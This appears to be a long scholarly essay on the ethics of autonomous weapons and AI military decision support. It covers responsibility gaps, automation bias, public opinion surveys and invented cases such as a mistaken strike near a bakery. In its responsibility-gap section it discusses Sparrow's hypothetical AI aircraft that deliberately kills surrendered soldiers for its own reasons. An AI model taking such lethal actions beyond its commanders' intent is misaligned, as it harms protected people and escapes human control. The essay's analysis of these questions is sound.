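Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that something would be wrong even with a machine that never chose the wrong target. Because killing is so serious, they held, whoever does it should act for the right reasons, such as protecting innocent people from the person attacked, and a machine cannot act for such reasons. They compared it to a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. Most people would not want him there, even if he shot only lawful targets.

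The comparison is inexact because the racist is disturbing for his bad reasons, and a machine has no reasons. Nobody objects to a bullet because it lacks the right motive. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons carry out rules that people gave them and don't decide anything, so the reasons that count are those of the people who use them.

Schwarz and Renic doubt that this is enough when nobody can know in advance exactly what the system will do. A commander who sends a missile at a bridge has reasons for attacking that bridge. If she sends a drone to hunt for fighters across a district for a week, she has reasons for attacking fighters in general, but she knows nothing about the particular people it kills. The right-reasons objection is therefore stronger the more loosely people define the task. A commander can largely meet it by limiting the drone to one place, one hour and one kind of target.

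Even a drone that ranges over a wide area might be the lesser evil, because most civilians would rather live near a racist soldier who hits only lawful targets than near a decent one who often misses.

### Killing as routine

Renic and Schwarz focus more on what happens to the people around a machine than on what the machine lacks. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres and identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. People judge less for themselves when an authority has approved the violence (authorisation). Small, repeated tasks give them fewer occasions to ask questions (routinisation). They also feel less restraint towards victims they have learned to see as less than human (dehumanisation).

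Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen three conditions: operators defer to a system that seems neutral and expert, each of them handles one step of a procedure, and they see targets as statistical patterns. They find the same conditions in earlier cases. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by body counts, which encouraged units to treat almost anyone as an enemy. US officials first justified drone strikes as a response to confirmed senior terrorists, but the standard loosened as the killing became routine. One intelligence source said analysts stopped using targets' names and called them "selectors". Renic and Schwarz say, however, that autonomous weapons are not morally close to the mass murders of the twentieth century.

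A defender of autonomous weapons can cite this same history in their favor, since humans carried out all of those killings and human involvement did not prevent them. Renic and Schwarz accept that people constantly fall short, but reply that a person, unlike a machine, is at least capable of seeing that it is time to stop.

The evidence from drones is also more mixed than their main argument suggests. In a note, they acknowledge many accounts of drone crews who felt close to the people they watched and suffered for it. They see the dehumanisation mainly among policymakers. This suggests that quotas and loose standards do more damage than screens do. The claim about detachment is partly a prediction, which armies could test by measuring how often crews call off attacks under different systems.

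### Do the objections apply to advice?

With a decision-support system, a person still has to approve the attack. That person can recognise the victim as a human being, act for good reasons and refuse approval, so the objections from dignity and right reasons are much weaker. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference here between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

Requiring human approval makes a difference only to the extent that the approver is free to refuse. Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report that people using systems like the US military's Project Maven may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. That leaves an average of 45 seconds per target, if the officer does nothing else. An officer can't find out who is sleeping in a cellar in that time, though it might be enough to assess a tank in an open field.

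The argument about routine applies to advice more directly than the other arguments do. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz says systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to find targets in Gaza, are not autonomous weapons but still erode restraint by placing people in a faster chain of action. Heller answers that this depends on how good the advice is. He sees no harm in soldiers relying on it if it helps them find lawful targets more accurately and fewer civilians die. He even says people should be out of the loop whenever the machine is trustworthy.

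That conclusion follows if accuracy is all that matters. But a system that recommends only lawful targets can still lead to many attacks that no sensible commander would have ordered, so someone has to be able to decide that a lawful attack is not worth making.

### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to the commentators. The program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Analysts later considered it the move that won the game.

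In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson thinks commanders will face moves with the same "unpredictable brilliance" as AlphaGo's. A machine adviser is most useful to an army when it gives better advice than anything the staff would have thought of, but this is also when its advice looks most like an error. If the system cannot explain its advice, the commander has to choose between trusting it and trusting her own judgement.

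Simpson argues that a commander should sometimes trust an AI system's plan without an explanation. She has a duty to achieve her objective with as little risk to her troops and to civilians as possible, so if the army knows that the system's plan will do this better, she must follow it. He considers the objection that a patient may reasonably prefer a doctor who can explain a treatment over a machine that gets better results. But the patient is risking his own health, while a commander who insists on an explanation is risking other people's lives.

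The argument is strong, but much depends on what the army knows. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises. Officers would have done much the same in 950 cases, and 912 of those recommendations work. The other 50 surprise the officers, and 30 of those recommendations work.

| Recommendation | Number | Worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by officers | 950 | 912 | 96% |
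| Surprising to officers | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |

A commander who receives a surprising recommendation should judge it by the 60% figure rather than the 94.2%, and compare that 60% with how often the officers' own plans would have worked in those 50 situations. The system is still the better guide if their plans would have worked 20 times, but not if they would have worked 40 times. Armies can compare the plans in a simulation, although, as Simpson says, the real enemy will not behave exactly as the simulated one did.

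Following such advice can be right, as an expanded version of Simpson's own example shows. In the original, the system recommends sending a tank into a town, where an army would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets. The system may have calculated that few enemy soldiers are in the streets and that only a tank can reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes its defences, but the commander cannot see this reasoning. The expanded version adds that in simulations of similar towns, the system's surprising plans took the objective 40 times out of 50, while the officers' plans took it 30 times and lost more soldiers. The residents have also left, a drone shows empty streets, and the tank can turn back after the first block.

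The commander should probably send the tank. She can explain why she trusts the plan, even though she cannot explain why it is good. It puts the crew in more danger than the usual plan would and the infantry in less, and all of them accepted that their commanders might ask this of them. Rejecting the plan because it looks strange would mean accepting a worse chance of success and more deaths.

Suppose the same system recommends destroying an apartment building on the edge of the town, where twelve people live. The commander can see no military use for the building, and the system gives no reason except that the strike will make it easier to hold the bridge. She should refuse unless her staff can find out what makes the building a military target. She has to weigh twelve lives against a military advantage, and she doesn't know what the advantage is. The system's record of taking bridges doesn't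 show how well it judges whether taking one is worth twelve lives. Simpson notes that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. Similarly, a system designed only to maximize the chance of completing the mission might destroy the building to raise that chance by one percentage point.

The residents, unlike the tank crew, never agreed to run risks for this army. Simpson himself holds that autonomous weapons must not make soldiers safer by putting civilians in greater danger, and there is no good reason to exempt systems that only give advice. The case would be harder if the system had a long record of saving civilians by recommending strikes for reasons nobody understood. Rejecting its advice might then lead to more than twelve deaths. Even so, an army could reasonably decide never to kill identifiable civilians for a reason no one can state, and accept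 that more people will sometimes die as a result.

*Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) proposes that armies should authorise AI systems for combat if the systems give clear, explainable reasons for their actions. An army that authorised only these systems would lose useful advice from systems that can't explain it, and more of its soldiers would die. It makes more sense to demand an explanation when the advice would put civilians at risk, and to accept a good record instead when only soldiers bear the risk.

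### How a machine differs from a subordinate

Commanders also take advice from people who cannot explain it. An experienced sergeant may say that a street feels wrong, and a sensible lieutenant will listen. Unlike machines, human subordinates panic, lie and take revenge. So it is fair to ask why delegating to a machine should be worse.

One difference between a human subordinate and a machine is that the subordinate can understand what an order is for. *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) describes a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, on its way to destroy a radar station. A family drives past at the last moment, and the weapon may attack anyway. A lieutenant with the same mission would know that the order to destroy the radar was not an order to kill the family. Engineers could teach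 the weapon to look for cars, but the lieutenant would know this even if no one had thought of cars in advance. This difference may well shrink, since recent language models can already interpret a commander's purpose to some extent, and Nalin and Tripodi expect that machines may one day make ethical decisions much as people do.

A subordinate can also refuse an order. Machines can do something similar, as language models did when they turned down Mavi and colleagues' unlawful requests. But whoever controls a model can retrain it or replace it with one that complies. A government that wants soldiers to commit a massacre needs many willing people, any of whom may refuse, warn the victims or talk to a journalist. With machines, it may need only a few technicians. Renic and Schwarz's examples show that soldiers refuse less often than one would hope, but even a small chance of refusal makes some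 orders risky to give.

Finally, a court can punish a subordinate and so acknowledge to a victim's family that someone wronged them, which an army can't do by switching off a faulty machine. Nalin and Tripodi suggest that if commanders chose the right system for the mission and it made an unexpected mistake, the army should treat this like a human mistake made in good faith. The comparison is imperfect. We excuse a soldier's honest mistake because he tried to get it right, but a machine has no good faith, so the question is whether the people who tested and chose it were careful enough. If they were, there may be nobody to blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

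In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues from experience for keeping a person in charge. By his account, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009 when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he gave permission to fire. His men hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

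He thinks that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he argues that letting a machine make the decision itself would be a mistake in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. People read such scenes by inferring intentions, he says, and more data will not give a machine that ability.

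His story does not prove this. A well-trained officer with every advantage still shot his own men, the kind of error Heller hopes machines will reduce. Ramos's claim that AI can never acquire the necessary judgement is also much stronger than one battle can support. The account does show how a person takes ownership of a bad decision, and why a commander might want a machine to argue with him but not to replace him.

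Heller and Ramos disagree about human judgement, yet both think autonomous weapons are most promising in the air and at sea and least promising in a crowded street. The moral arguments likewise make delegation easiest to justify when the target is a rocket or an unmanned drone, the task is narrow and few civilians are near, and hardest to justify when a machine would pick out individual people in a town over a long period. In cases between these, a machine may reasonably do much of the searching and planning, provided that someone has enough time and information to reject its proposal.

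### What the public accepts

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 adults about military AI in early 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). These are the average ratings in three of the countries:

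| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| Recommending evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that jam communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 |
| Identifying targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

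Respondents were less supportive of lethal uses even when AI only gives advice. Identifying targets for air strikes scored about 0.4 points lower than finding supply routes. Removing human control also reduced support most when the system kills. Support fell by 0.51 to 0.65 points between suggesting attacks and carrying them out automatically. For non-lethal uses, it fell by at most 0.23 points between recommending evacuation routes and jamming communications. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK.

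General optimism about AI predicted support better than moral views did. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of AI's perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses overall, and each extra point of willingness to use military force with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to machines that kill had almost no relationship with overall support (−0.01), but was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. When standardised so that predictors can be compared fairly, its effect on support for that weapon was −0.17, compared with 0.74 for perceived benefits.

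Each combination of lethality and automation had only one example, so respondents may have been reacting to the example itself rather than to its lethality or automation. The autonomous weapon was a defensive system, and an offensive one might have scored lower. In the three countries in the table, between 23% and 33% of respondents did not rate the autonomous weapon.

Governments fight in their citizens' name, so they have reason to care about these opinions. The low scores for autonomous killing also suggest that many people besides philosophers are uneasy about it. But finding AI useful at work does not justify letting a machine kill someone, and the survey included no country with a war on its own territory, where people are most likely to be the targets. A weapon that would kill the same people in the same way also cannot be acceptable in France, where it scored 4.42, and wrong in Britain,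 where it scored 3.89.

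## Who is responsible when a shared decision goes wrong?

Ramos knew he was responsible when his platoon shot two of its own men, because he had given the order. If software had compared the reports and recommended the shot, its developers and the soldiers who supplied its data would also have contributed to the shooting, and each could have blamed the others. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame in such cases.

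People disagree partly because they use "responsible" to mean different things. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. An answerable person owes others an explanation and perhaps an apology, while a blameworthy person also deserves resentment or censure. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky but sensible operation is answerable to the family but not blameworthy. Compensation is separate, since a government can pay for a harm even if nobody did anything wrong.

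### When is blame fair?

People usually think blame is fair only if a person knew enough, had control and had some real connection to the harm. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives a similar list: the person must be free and able to make the decision, have the relevant knowledge, and be able to foresee the consequences. A person who was coerced, or who could not have foreseen the result, has an excuse.

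All three conditions weaken when a commander has six minutes to approve a strike that software has proposed. She knows the truck scored 0.87, but not how often harmless trucks score as high. She can refuse, but she has no time to check the file or develop another plan. Her approval is also only one of many decisions behind the strike, since other people chose the training images, the threshold and the census.

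None of this automatically excuses the commander. Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is her own fault, for instance because she skipped the training on what the scores mean. The long chain of contributors is also a poor excuse. Oimann (2023) points out in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) that subordinates have always had some freedom in carrying out orders, yet their superiors remain responsible. Her best excuse is that she did not know, and could not have found out in time, how likely the software was to be wrong.

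### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the maker is at fault if the machine does not work as specified, and the user is at fault for misusing it. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the maker nor the user may be able to predict what it will do. Himmelreich quotes Matthias's conclusion that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

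In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

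Sparrow first considered the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyers took on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict. He thought blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

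Sparrow argued that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander, who did not control the choice. An officer who orders an artillery barrage, by contrast, is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, since a shell does not choose where to land.

The remaining candidate is the machine, but holding it responsible makes sense only if someone could punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, and the army would have lost its main reason for building it.

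Sparrow added the moral premise that an army may use a weapon only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought we owe even an enemy this much respect, and that the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He accepted that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths, but thought it wrong to adopt a weapon that typically causes such deaths. He compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed.

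The argument applies less directly to software that only gives advice, because a person still decides. But Sparrow thought a version of the problem remains. For example, fighter pilots may rely on a display that uses AI to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the death.

Oimann sorts the replies to this argument by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She sets aside easy cases, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians. The hard cases are those in which nobody meant harm or was careless.

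She also warns against two confusions. Some critics deny the gap because they can always find someone responsible for the design, but Sparrow asked who is responsible for the use. Others confuse the gap with the "problem of many hands", which differs because a group is responsible for the harm, although blaming any one member seems unfair.

### The people behind the software

The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that there is a responsibility gap. His blog post *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that Sparrow's picture is incoherent because in it a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, either the weapon is a real agent and is responsible for what it does, or it is something like an institution that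 people have built into a machine. In the second case the decisions are theirs, and the remaining problem is how to divide the blame among them.

This describes most decision-support software well, but Robillard's argument against Sparrow is too quick. A six-year-old makes real decisions and is not fully responsible for them, so the idea of an agent that decides without deserving blame is coherent. And if a thousand people each made a small, reasonable choice, tracing the result back to them may not identify anyone who did wrong.

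### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, challenge Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They agree that a responsibility gap can exist in ordinary life, as when two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen. But they see no gap when a militia leader gives children rifles, because it is negligent to hand a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, as it would be to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. By the same reasoning, whoever sends out a robot that is not quite fit to make moral decisions is responsible for what it does.

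Simpson and Müller do accept another kind of responsibility gap, which they explain using the example of a bridge. Officials and engineers decide how reliable the bridge must be, given its cost, its usefulness and who would be hurt if it failed. Simpson and Müller call this the tolerance level. The builder is to blame if the bridge collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete, and the driver is to blame if it collapses under a seven-ton truck when the limit is five tons. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and making it stronger would have wasted money that others needed more, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

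They apply the same scheme to weapons. Officials must set the required reliability, engineers must achieve it, and commanders must use the weapon only within its limits. Suppose the standard allows one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants. If everyone has done their job, nobody is to blame for that one civilian's death, although it is still a tragedy.

A single wrongful strike therefore shows very little about whether the weapon meets the standard. Suppose the standard allows one wrongful strike in 100, and each strike is independent of the others. In 200 strikes, a weapon that exactly meets the standard will make at least three wrongful strikes about a third of the time, and eight or more only about one time in a thousand. Investigators of one wrongful strike therefore need the weapon's record from many others.

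It also has to be fair to impose the remaining risk on civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller start from a puzzle that the philosopher James Lenman devised, in which 20 million people face a deadly danger:

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
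| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. The unequal reduction, which Simpson and Müller added, leaves nobody worse off. They argue that autonomous weapons can do the same, with the attacker's soldiers escaping danger altogether and the other side's civilians facing less danger than human soldiers would have caused. They therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible.

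This reply is the most useful because it gives officials something to measure. Its weak point is the comparison with an all-human force, since an army may carry out many more strikes once it has the machines. Oimann objects that calling the deaths accidents explains the gap away without filling it. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, rejects the related view that such gaps need not trouble us, arguing that a responsibility gap is by nature something people can't be indifferent to. But the relatives of the dead can still ask officials why they accepted that level of risk, and the officials should have to answer even if they did nothing wrong.

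### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich accepts Sparrow's premise that responsibility requires control, but denies that commanders lack control. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if, in relevantly similar situations, it would always happen if she gave a certain order and never happen if she didn't.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. By this definition, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a very similar situation it might have bombed another or none. But she does control whether people in the region risk being bombed by the drone at all, because it will bomb no one unless she gives the order.

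To show that this is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer does not control which one dies, yet nobody would deny that he is responsible. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. In another example, a mountain rescue leader sends a team to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a rescuer die. The leader must answer for taking the risk, but whether she is to blame depends on the evidence she had and what her role required.

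One odd result is that two commanders who send out identical drones with equal care are responsible for the same risk, even if one drone kills prisoners and the other finds nothing. This seems right as a judgement of the commanders, but it may not satisfy the prisoners' families, who want someone to answer for the deaths and not only for the risk.

A commander who approves a strike on one particular truck has more control than Himmelreich's argument requires, because the strike happens only if she approves it. She therefore cannot claim that the machine decided. She could still argue that she had no way of knowing the truck was harmless, since Himmelreich deliberately sets aside the question of what a person must know to be responsible. Whether this excuses her depends on what she knew, or should have known, about how often the software was wrong.

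### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Armies already have a system for dividing responsibility. Schulzke argued in 2013 that if autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can all be responsible for what the weapons do. The philosopher Sven Nyholm reached a similar conclusion by treating a military robot as a partner under human supervision. He compared the robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches.

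Oimann warns that under this approach, the army may treat a commander unjustly if it blames her for the software's mistakes merely because of her rank. A commander trains her soldiers and learns what to expect of them, but other people train the software. Schulzke's answer is better because it includes the software's creators, though people still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to each party.

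Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, which they call a "blank check". In return for the prestige of an office, the person would answer for actions they are connected to only by this agreement.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy removes her from command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her.

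A general who signs a "blank cheque", agreeing in advance to take the blame for what the software does, gives the public someone to hold responsible and has a strong reason to ask hard questions about the software before it is used. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. Oimann objects that such arrangements settle who will pay compensation or accept blame, while victims may want to see the person who wronged them punished. Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that people have long disagreed about how much weight such feelings should have. A more practical worry is that a minister might sign, apologise after each disaster and stay in office.

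Devitt suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for machines that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. It would resemble an advance care directive, in which patients tell doctors what to do if they later become unable to decide. Before signing, commanders would study the system in exercises and simulations. They could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, or speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for months, so that people could judge each decision. It is fairer to blame a commander who has done this, because she knows what she is accepting. But she still can't foresee everything, and a directive written for open country may not suit a town.

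### The nearest person takes the blame

The theories so far are about who deserves blame, but armies may blame someone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common pattern after accidents with automated systems, in which a human operator with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the reputation of the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

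One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just as the speed readings failed.

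An officer who approves targets from a list is in a similar position. She is the last person to act before the strike, so investigators can easily find her, and the rule that a human must decide makes her look like the cause. A human in the loop can therefore make it easier to assign blame without improving the decision. In what Filler calls "moral car washing", senior leaders say that they lacked the knowledge or control to be responsible, and the blame moves down to their subordinates.

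In *The AI Commander Problem* (2022), the political scientist James Johnson considered it unrealistic to hope that AI will make up for human weakness in combat while humans keep meaningful control, given the speed of future fighting and the way people's thinking changes when they work closely with machines. He argued that AI systems would become strategic actors in practice without being appointed to command. The officer would keep the formal authority, and with it the blame, while much of the real authority moved to the machine.

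Johnson makes a prediction about psychology that experiments on how people respond to machine advice can test. Filler agrees that the danger exists but doesn't think it excuses the commander. Filler compares a commander who acts on an algorithm's advice without questioning it to one who orders fire based on an unverified report, and holds that both chose to give up their responsibility. That is fair if the commander could have questioned the advice, but if her superiors gave her 80 targets an hour, the choice was mostly her superiors'.

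### What a log can prove

Filler also argues that machines can make it easier to hold people accountable. Human decisions in war have always been hard to reconstruct, because people act on fear, memory and half-heard reports, and later remember events in ways that suit them. Software can record the information that was available and the options that someone rejected. This record provides evidence for holding a person to account, but Filler does not think it is accountability in itself, which requires a person who must answer for the result. The legal scholar Dan Saxon expects that recordings from autonomous drones might eventually make individual criminal responsibility easier to establish.

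Oimann replies that people who expect records to settle who is responsible confuse causing an outcome with being to blame for it. Investigators would learn only who contributed what, even from a perfect log. They would still have to decide whether each contribution was wrong.

A log can show that a commander did not exercise judgement much more easily than it can show that she did. Suppose it shows that she opened a seven-page file, looked only at the first page and approved the strike 42 seconds later. This proves that she did not read the warning on page five, and it is strong evidence that she did not think hard about the case. If the log instead shows that she opened all seven pages and took five minutes, she may have weighed the evidence carefully, or she may have clicked through the file while talking on the phone. Officers who know that logs can be used against them in this way will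 learn to open every page, even if they do not read it.

Logs also tend to cover the people who use the software, so they may record every click by the commander but omit the general's phone call demanding more strikes before dawn. Better records could then make the moral crumple zone worse, because they provide precise evidence against the people at the end of the chain but none against those who set their working conditions. Filler's proposals partly address this problem, since they also require armies to link design compromises, accepted risks and operational shortcuts to identifiable people. To judge the commander's 42 seconds, investigators would also need to know how many files she received that night and who set that number.

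### The bakery strike

In the invented example of the truck beside the bakery, suppose the commander approved the strike, the truck was carrying flour, and the bomb killed eleven people. The software had predicted two deaths, but nine more people were sheltering in the cellar.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In open country, 19 of 20 trucks with scores this high were launchers. In towns, only 14 of 20 were. The manual gave both figures. | Show the town figure on the screen |
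| Data officer | The census was from before the war, and many families had moved. Headquarters had not answered two requests for new figures. | Mark the estimate of deaths as out of date |
| Analyst | Drone video from two mornings showed men unloading sacks. The analyst put a note about this on page five. | Move the note to page one, or not nominate the truck |
| Commander | The score, the predicted deaths, the legal opinion and the countdown | Refuse, or ask what else the truck might be |

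No one had all the relevant information. A town figure of 14 in 20 means a 70% chance that the truck was a launcher, even before anyone considered the sacks. The evidence was therefore too weak to meet the unit's own threshold of 80%.

The developer had measured and disclosed how often the software was wrong in towns, so this is not the gap that Sparrow described. By Sparrow's reasoning, disclosing a limitation passes responsibility to those who use the system anyway. The developer could reply, as Nalin and Tripodi expect developers to, that it finished the code long before the strike and without the facts of that night. That is a fair defence of the individual mistake, but it does little to justify leaving such an important figure in a manual.

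For Simpson and Müller, blame would depend on what the software was approved for. If the approval covered only open country, whoever sent it into the town is to blame for the deaths. If it covered towns too, the officials who accepted an error rate of six trucks in every 20 must show that human analysts would have put the residents in more danger.

Himmelreich holds the commander answerable because she controlled whether the strike took place. Blame depends on what she could have known. Filler would judge her more harshly, because a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable is not entitled to rely on it. That standard seems right if the army gave her time to learn the system, but too harsh if she received it the week before the strike.

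Robillard's view makes all four people part of the decision but does not rank them. Schulzke would hold the developer, the commander and her superiors responsible. Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, responsibility falls on whoever signed for it beforehand, who might be a minister with no knowledge of the town.

The analyst probably deserves the most blame of the four, because the analyst saw the sacks and nominated the truck anyway, even though moving a note would have taken seconds. The analyst is less to blame if they had forty files to finish that night. The data officer tried to correct the figures but should have labelled the estimate. Investigators who wanted a quick result would probably blame the analyst or the commander, because their names are on the file.

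Suppose that one officer at headquarters had read the manual, sent the software into the town anyway, and ignored both requests for new population figures. That officer would meet the conditions for blame more fully than any of the four, having had the knowledge, the power to stop the deployment, and weeks to think about it. A log of the strike that begins when the truck first appears on a screen would not include that officer's name.

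## How do people decide when a machine advises them?

It is fairer to blame a commander for approving a bad strike if a competent person in her place would have noticed the mistake. Armies that rely on human review assume that a competent person often would. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a flour truck because software flagged it, and an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the software did not flag it. Most of the experiments below measure only errors of commission. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

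### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, try to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, but they chose at random whether the advice would be right.

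Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice agrees with the respondent about half the time. If few people changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, then respondents switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer rose from 20% for people with the lowest scores to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people had high scores. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and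 only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Skill also affected how often people changed their answers. With an AI adviser, people who had identified no practice aircraft correctly changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested, changing about 20% of their answers when it was well tested and 16% when it was still in testing.

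However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Half of the advice was right, and the average respondent had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. A respondent who was guessing would do no worse by taking the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who is misled by it.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for actual mistakes. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They included only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

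The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds with an AI adviser, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex, skill and AI background.

The true gap may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If both groups did about as well in the real rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly one right answer in nine and civilians one in three.

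The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and more than half of those invited did not finish the survey. They were also students identifying drawings of aircraft, and no lives were at stake.

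### Following a random robot

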